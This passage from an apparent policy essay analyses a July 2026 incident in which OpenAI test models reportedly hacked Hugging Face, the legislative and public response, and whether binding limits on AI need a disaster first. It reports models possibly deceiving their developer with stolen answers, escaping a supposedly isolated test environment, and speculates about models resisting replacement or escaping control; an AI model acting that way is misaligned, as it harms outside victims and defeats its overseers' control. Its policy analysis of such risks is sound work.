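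- **Deception.** The models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every means they could find. It is not clear whether they tried to hide anything.
- **Testing.** The law exempts behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, but it had not planned an attack on a real company, so the exemption probably does not apply.
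- **Danger.** The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was small and the link to any mass harm is indirect.

Even where the laws require a report, it needs to include little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to lower the reporting threshold and to cover models that companies use only internally, which will often be the most capable ones. They consider the present rules circular, since officials may need a report to find out whether an incident was serious enough to require one.

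The federal executive branch had also acted before July. An executive order in early June asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Around the same time, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the break-in, and then agreed to its general release.

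In November, the Australian government was still planning what Information Age called a "crackdown" and had not yet put it into law. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, before the break-in, but Arnold and Llerena expect its enforcement to give European officials information about such incidents that American officials may lack.

The firmest restraint that followed directly from the break-in was self-imposed. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause some of its training. Nobody outside OpenAI could have compelled it to keep these measures in place.

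### How far the incident moved anyone

The break-in could still lead Congress to adopt these proposals, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill led it to pass the older oil spill bill. Congress has adopted none of them so far, so it is too early to say whether the break-in will give rise to a lasting limit. But its effect, if any, on people's positions can already be checked.

The best evidence that the incident influenced lawmakers comes from the Senate. In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to set up a federal programme for testing advanced AI. They pressed for a vote on it in September 2026, in a letter that Solender (2026) quotes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that recent break-ins by groups of AI agents "have removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. But the senators had proposed the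 programme before any of those break-ins, so they were presumably referring to other people's doubts. Solender also links that week's renewed activity in Congress, two months after the break-in, mostly to the warnings from company employees.

The July incident looks even weaker as a shock when compared with an event in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. This demonstration had no victim, but it alarmed national security officials and bank regulators. Within about ten weeks, an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone had issued its executive order, imposed export controls on two models and delayed a third. The July break-in had a real victim but produced mostly bills and statements.

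One likely reason is that officials could respond to Mythos with powers they already had, whereas new rules on testing inside a company would probably need a vote in Congress. Another is that the administration had already shifted by July and may have felt it had done enough. The events may also have had a combined effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. That fits the research suggesting that policy windows open as similar events accumulate.

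There is no new restraint for an opposing shock to test, but what a country could lose by slowing down is already a strong argument against one. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. The governments that banned cloning had no large investment in it to protect, whereas Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

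### The company's account as advertising

OpenAI stood to gain from how it described the incident. Kahn and Forlini observed that a company that announces its model hacked another firm unaided is making both an alarming admission and "a subtle brag". In its statement, OpenAI described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to its models. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's testing laboratory. He called the claim that the test environment was highly isolated "either a cop out or a marketing strategy".

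This reading explains the tone of OpenAI's statement better than the decision to publish it. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI risked being found out if it stayed silent. The admission also embarrassed OpenAI. Williams asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. If OpenAI had only wanted to impress customers, it could have told a less damaging story.

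An AI developer may want people to think that what escaped was extraordinarily powerful, and so do campaigners for regulation. The developer's incentive is unusual, because a company responsible for an oil spill wants people to think the accident was small and its cause was mundane. The public therefore has reason to wait for independent evidence. On 29 July OpenAI said that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

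Alex Bores, the New York legislator who signed the statement of 3 September, made a related criticism of the calls to slow down. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

Others also saw the incident as support for what they already wanted. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because investigating an attack looks much like preparing one, so the company instead used an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to draw the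 opposite lesson and restrict open models with advanced hacking capabilities.

### Polls, and what it is too early to judge

The polls published around the incident can't show whether it changed public opinion. Lieu's announcement of 23 July cites a recent survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI cited the group's own poll from just before the November election, in which 81 per cent wanted candidates who support AI safety. Neither the announcement nor the article gives the question wording or exact dates. The questions evidently differed, so the drop from 86 to 81 per cent is not evidence of a change in opinion. Both organisations also campaign for regulation.

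An older and better documented survey suggests that support for regulation had little room to grow. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough, and 21 per cent said too far. If the break-in changed anything, it may have changed how much people cared about the subject compared with prices or health care, which a question about support for regulation would not measure.

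The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. He hopes to pass his bill in the final weeks of the old Congress. In the new Congress, any bill will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) expects that threat to favour light regulation.

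If a law passes in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of it is due to the July 2026 incident, because warnings from company employees, the change of majority and further incidents could also be causes. In November, outages disrupted email, banking and air travel. The administration says they were unconnected, but Giella reports that they increased concern about AI. The text of a law may be the best evidence of the incident's influence. If Congress removes the exception for testing from the AI Kill Switch Act, or extends reporting to models that companies have not released, the break-in would be the obvious reason.

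The lack of a law after four and a half months is also weak evidence that the incident won't lead to one. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and at that pace it would pass a law on AI in December 2027.

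## Whether limits on AI need a disaster first

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to restrain it only after a disaster, and a few campaigners have said openly that they hope for one. Hardly anyone sets out the argument for waiting in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Binding limits on AI require more political will than governments now have.
2. Only visible harm will create that will.
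3. The harm will come while governments can still act on it.
4. Governments will then restrain AI instead of building more of it for defence.

If governments will limit AI only after a disaster, campaigning beforehand achieves little, and campaigners should save their money and credibility for the months afterward. But someone can accept that premise and still doubt that the disaster will come in time.

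### Whether governments lack the will

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London international affairs institute Chatham House, makes the best case that limits on AI need a disaster first. The United States can regulate its AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. Most other governments want access to the technology, and their regulators have little money compared with the industry. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which by the paper's estimate is less than the major developers spend in a week.

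The paper appeared in March 2026, before the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown and before Democrats won control of Congress. Those changes have probably weakened some of the domestic obstacles, but the United States and China are still rivals.

Most Americans said they wanted limits on AI before the July break-in at Hugging Face. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 per cent favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations exist, and 16 per cent were opposed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) dates the off-switch poll that Ted Lieu cited for his bill to 10 and 11 June 2026. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), dated three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky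 system.

Such proposals are easy to support in a poll. The question about a pause mentioned no drawbacks, and people who support a pause may not care much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. It argues that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and interest groups mostly decide it. So governments do lack the will to limit AI, partly because the public, though most people agree that AI needs limits, does not see the issue as urgent.

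### Whether only harm can create it

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. They base this mainly on three earlier crises. The banking collapse of 2007–08 hit every major economy at once, regulators understood how it spread, and it led to stricter international rules on how much capital banks must hold. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but few international rules followed because no institution had the job of writing them. COVID-19 did far more damage than either but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic.

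This comparison helps explain why some crises lead to rules and others don't. It can't show that rules need a crisis, because all three cases are crises. None of them produced a ban or moratorium on a technology, either. The paper's own example of a treaty text prepared in advance is the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced CFCs. Governments adopted that agreement without a disaster, and they also banned blinding lasers without one.

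Some campaigners argue that AI, unlike oil or nuclear power, could be limited without a disaster first. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting without risking their own lives, but a single accident with a very advanced AI might kill everyone, including them. Officials who understood this, they say, would treat it like the threat of war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do, for example, before anyone had detonated one.

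The nuclear example is less encouraging than it looks, because fear may make officials act early without making them give up a technology. Governments that foresaw the power of the bomb built it. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

Officials also have to believe the warning. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that one in three of the lawmakers the campaign group met gave its campaign their public support. The campaign describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. That is a good result without a disaster, but lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and supporting a campaign commits them to much less than voting for a ban.

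### What changes people's minds

Focus groups provide the most direct evidence on the July break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and in August, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script about AI risk. In the first script, the reason given for taking catastrophe seriously was that the company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced those warnings with the story of the break-in, and participants no longer found catastrophe far-fetched. Most had not heard of the break-in before the session, which took place three to four weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in it.

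The focus groups can't show how much of the change the story caused. The company rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, and no group heard the old version in August for comparison. First-round participants also already supported the six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. So the story seems to have changed what people believed about the danger more than what they wanted the government to do.

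News coverage of AI's risks can have a similar effect without an incident. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI* asked people whether laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. On average, 24 per cent said yes before seeing media items about AI and 39 per cent said yes afterwards. Support depended heavily on the item. It was 54 per cent after those from CNN and CNBC, but it fell after one from Fox News. Some of the change may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear when they were asked the same question again, and the figures don't show how long the effect lasted.

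Abstract warnings seem to work worst. Trippenbach and his colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that human extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through several years of open letters and summits, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

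The harm in that case did draw attention, which supports the argument for waiting. But the attention was on how chatbots treat vulnerable users, and a law on that subject might not slow the development of more powerful systems. Attention also may not lead to action. In survey experiments in several countries, economists found that political messages about AI's economic effects shifted people's policy preferences as expected but made them less likely to take part in political campaigns.

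Support for more regulation of AI rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66 per cent, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another October poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. The break-in may have contributed to the rise in support for more regulation, but the same ten months included the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, the companies' own calls for a slowdown and an election campaign.

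### Whether the warning would come in time

Recent experience suggests that a dangerous AI system might show signs of trouble before it is too late. This counts against the simplest version of what early writers on AI safety often assumed, which was that there would be no such signs. Companies retrain and replace their models frequently, so a model that predicted its own replacement might act clumsily instead of waiting until it was capable enough to succeed. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might be able to break into a computer system but overestimate its chances of getting away with it.

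Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think more warnings may come but doubt they will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make the kind of mistake that lets people switch it off. A warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system, and people could dismiss it as a contrived experiment or blame it on that system's stupidity. They also point out that danger need not grow in step with ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They add that the public gets used to each small failure, so a slightly worse one attracts little attention.

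Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug". People reacted more strongly to the break-ins of 2026, though no binding limit has followed so far. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on a fairly abrupt change from systems that fail harmlessly to systems that nobody can stop. If that change took many years, serious failures would probably happen along the way.

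But a disaster could come well before any catastrophe and still come too late for governments to restrain AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as the necessary hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. A government can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, though it can order a reactor to close. Barnett adds that it may be impossible to know when governments will lose this ability. The risk of acting too late is the most serious problem for the argument for waiting, because it applies even if AI develops slowly and there are plenty of warnings.

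Engineers may also learn less from an AI disaster than from other accidents. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced its probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA later sent seven Apollo missions to land on the moon, and six succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI developers, who respond to unwanted behaviour by retraining the model until it is rare, without finding out what caused it. In their view, a disaster might persuade governments to stop AI development but would not show anyone how to continue it safely.

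### Restraint or more AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects that after a large AI disaster people would say "shut it down" and the trillions invested in AI would be wasted. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* quotes him saying this at a conference in Singapore, where he was urging governments and the industry to act before that happened. Chernobyl is a less certain precedent than he implies, since Italy closed its reactors after the accident but France kept building them.

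Researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more general AI have proposed criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective limits. The event has to be reasonably likely, and has to happen early enough for governments to act. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected, or people won't change their minds. People also have to blame AI for it, and to oppose further AI development instead of asking for more of it. Someone has to have a suitable policy ready.

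Consider how these criteria apply to a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help:

- It is plausible, because the safeguards on AI models are imperfect.
- It would certainly be visceral, and probably sudden and unexpected as well.
- It might not leave governments time to act on AI. They would be struggling with the disease while companies went on developing more powerful models.
- People might never agree that AI was to blame. Scientists still dispute how COVID-19 began, and investigators would have to establish both where the disease came from and how much AI had contributed. The AI company might not have kept the relevant records.
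- It might increase support for AI, because doctors and researchers would be using AI to fight the disease.

An event that killed millions could therefore fail as a warning about AI. The researchers reach similar conclusions about several military uses of AI and about cyberattacks, and they think it quite plausible that no event will ever meet all the criteria. Their judgements are rough, and people who want a halt now have a motive to be pessimistic about waiting. But COVID-19 supports their conclusion in this example. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even the possibility of a laboratory leak did not lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although few researchers do such work and a ban would have cost little. By 2025 the United States was moving to end public funding for these experiments, but there was little international coordination.

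A cyberattack on a pipeline or power grid might be easier to connect with AI, but it would give governments an even stronger reason to want AI for defence. After finding that hackers had misused its model, Anthropic argued that the abilities they exploited also make the model crucial for cyber defence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a warning would slow a race between developers. In its model, each developer compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

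Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm to each developer, and the risk is 10 per cent whoever builds the system first. Each developer's expected loss is 10 units. If a warning shot convinces both that the harm would be 200 units, the expected loss rises to 20 whoever builds first, so neither has a new reason to hold back. Now suppose one developer thinks the risk is 5 per cent if it builds the system first and 15 per cent if its rival does. Building first reduces its expected loss by 10 units if the harm is 100 and by 20 if the harm is 200, so the warning gives this more confident developer a stronger reason to hurry.

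This result assumes that developers choose only between leading and following. Governments could change that choice by stopping both developers or by making whoever causes a disaster pay for it. The paper accepts that a warning severe enough to lead to such liability would make a difference. Its argument therefore gives good reason not to expect companies to restrain themselves after a disaster, but it doesn't show that governments would fail to restrain them.

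International limits would be harder to agree on than national ones. The aftermaths of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggest five conditions that help a shock lead to an international agreement. AI meets some of them much better than others:

1. A trusted institution can bring governments together and draft a text. The International Atomic Energy Agency did this after Chernobyl, but AI has no body with comparable authority.
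2. The cause is clear. Investigators can trace fallout to a particular reactor, whereas an AI failure might involve the model, the company that deployed it and a malicious user.
3. The harm crosses borders, as an AI disaster easily could.
4. Governments have compatible interests. The United States and China mostly see AI as a contest.
5. A workable remedy is available. Several proposals exist for AI, but governments have not agreed on one.

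Wilkinson and colleagues add that the harm should fall on all the major powers equally. If it fell on only one, the others could blame that country's carelessness or see a chance to overtake it. These conditions are based on only a few cases, and they explain agreements in general, not specifically agreements that impose limits. Chernobyl fit the conditions well, yet it led to no international limit on reactors.

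### Hoping for a disaster

Even if the argument for waiting were sound, hoping for a disaster would mean hoping that people die so that others will listen. Someone would then have to tell the survivors that experts had foreseen the danger but thought the public could not understand it without deaths. Most people who work on AI safety do so to prevent such harm, so hoping for it would also contradict the purpose of their work.

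The objection to hoping for a disaster does not apply to expecting one and preparing for it. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises are not desirable and call their own approach "second-best". Hoping for a disaster also has practical dangers, because people who want a warning may exaggerate ambiguous evidence or make less effort to prevent small failures. Some people who agree that policy changes in bursts prefer to wait for "windows of opportunity", which need not involve harm, since an election or a striking demonstration can also make officials pay attention.

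A disaster may also lead to rules against the wrong danger. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which some of its officials already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready. This might work, but the ban would be easier to attack later if the disaster used to justify it involved a different danger. Congress made a similar mistake on a smaller scale when it responded to a tanker spill by restricting offshore drilling.

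People may not recognise that AI caused a disaster. Suppose that an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines starts killing patients in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped following the story or settled on another explanation. Even if everyone accepts that AI was responsible, legislators might require better hospital software without limiting the development of more powerful models. Barnett and Scher (2025) worry about such "shallow, local patches" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

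### Preparing before a crisis

People who disagree about whether a disaster is necessary mostly agree that governments should prepare before one happens. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, with the scope, main obligations and technical language already settled. The rest should be separate parts that negotiators can select to fit the crisis, and existing institutions should handle as much of the enforcement as possible. Governments would also agree in advance on "red lines", or unacceptable risks, such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon. If a system crossed one, agreed procedures would begin without new negotiations.

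Their plan has a gap because it would postpone the difficult questions of enforcement and sovereignty until governments are ready to approve the treaty. Those questions now keep the United States and China from agreeing, so a text that leaves them open might not save much time. Definitions written in advance can also fail to cover the event that eventually happens, as the testing exception in Lieu's bill showed. Drafters could reduce that risk by checking their definitions against past incidents.

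Somebody also needs the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and giving governments temporary powers to demand data and restrict the operation of AI systems. These powers would take effect under conditions set in advance, and courts could review their use. Without these safeguards, a government could use a vague emergency as an excuse to control technology companies or their users.

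Companies would have to prepare too, because they hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the leading companies have set thresholds for tightening their own safeguards, but these mechanisms are internal to each company and deal with each type of hazard separately. In a crisis involving several companies or hazards, the people in charge might have to discuss some of the most important questions for the first time. Emergency contacts between companies and governments, joint exercises and a hotline between rival capitals would help. So would better methods for tracing an incident to a particular model, since people can't respond sensibly to a disaster without knowing its cause.

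Barnett and Scher also ask whether researchers could stage controlled demonstrations that work as convincing warnings. CivAI, a nonprofit, already does something similar for American officials. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, it has presented to a group of state legislators who study AI regulation and to staff of the federal standards agency, and its training tool has reached election officials in Arizona. The reaction to Mythos in April 2026 suggests that a demonstration can get a government to act quickly if the people who see it already have the power to do so. But a staged demonstration is easier to dismiss as contrived, so independent experts should be able to check it.

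The most urgent preparations are those that keep it possible to restrain AI later. Barnett argues that governments can preserve this option at relatively small cost if they act soon. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest investing in chips that report where and how people use them, which might help a government enforce a limit. Such measures need to come before a disaster, because chips already in use may lack the necessary features. Diplomats can write a treaty within months of a disaster, as they did after Chernobyl, but replacing the world's AI chips would take much longer.
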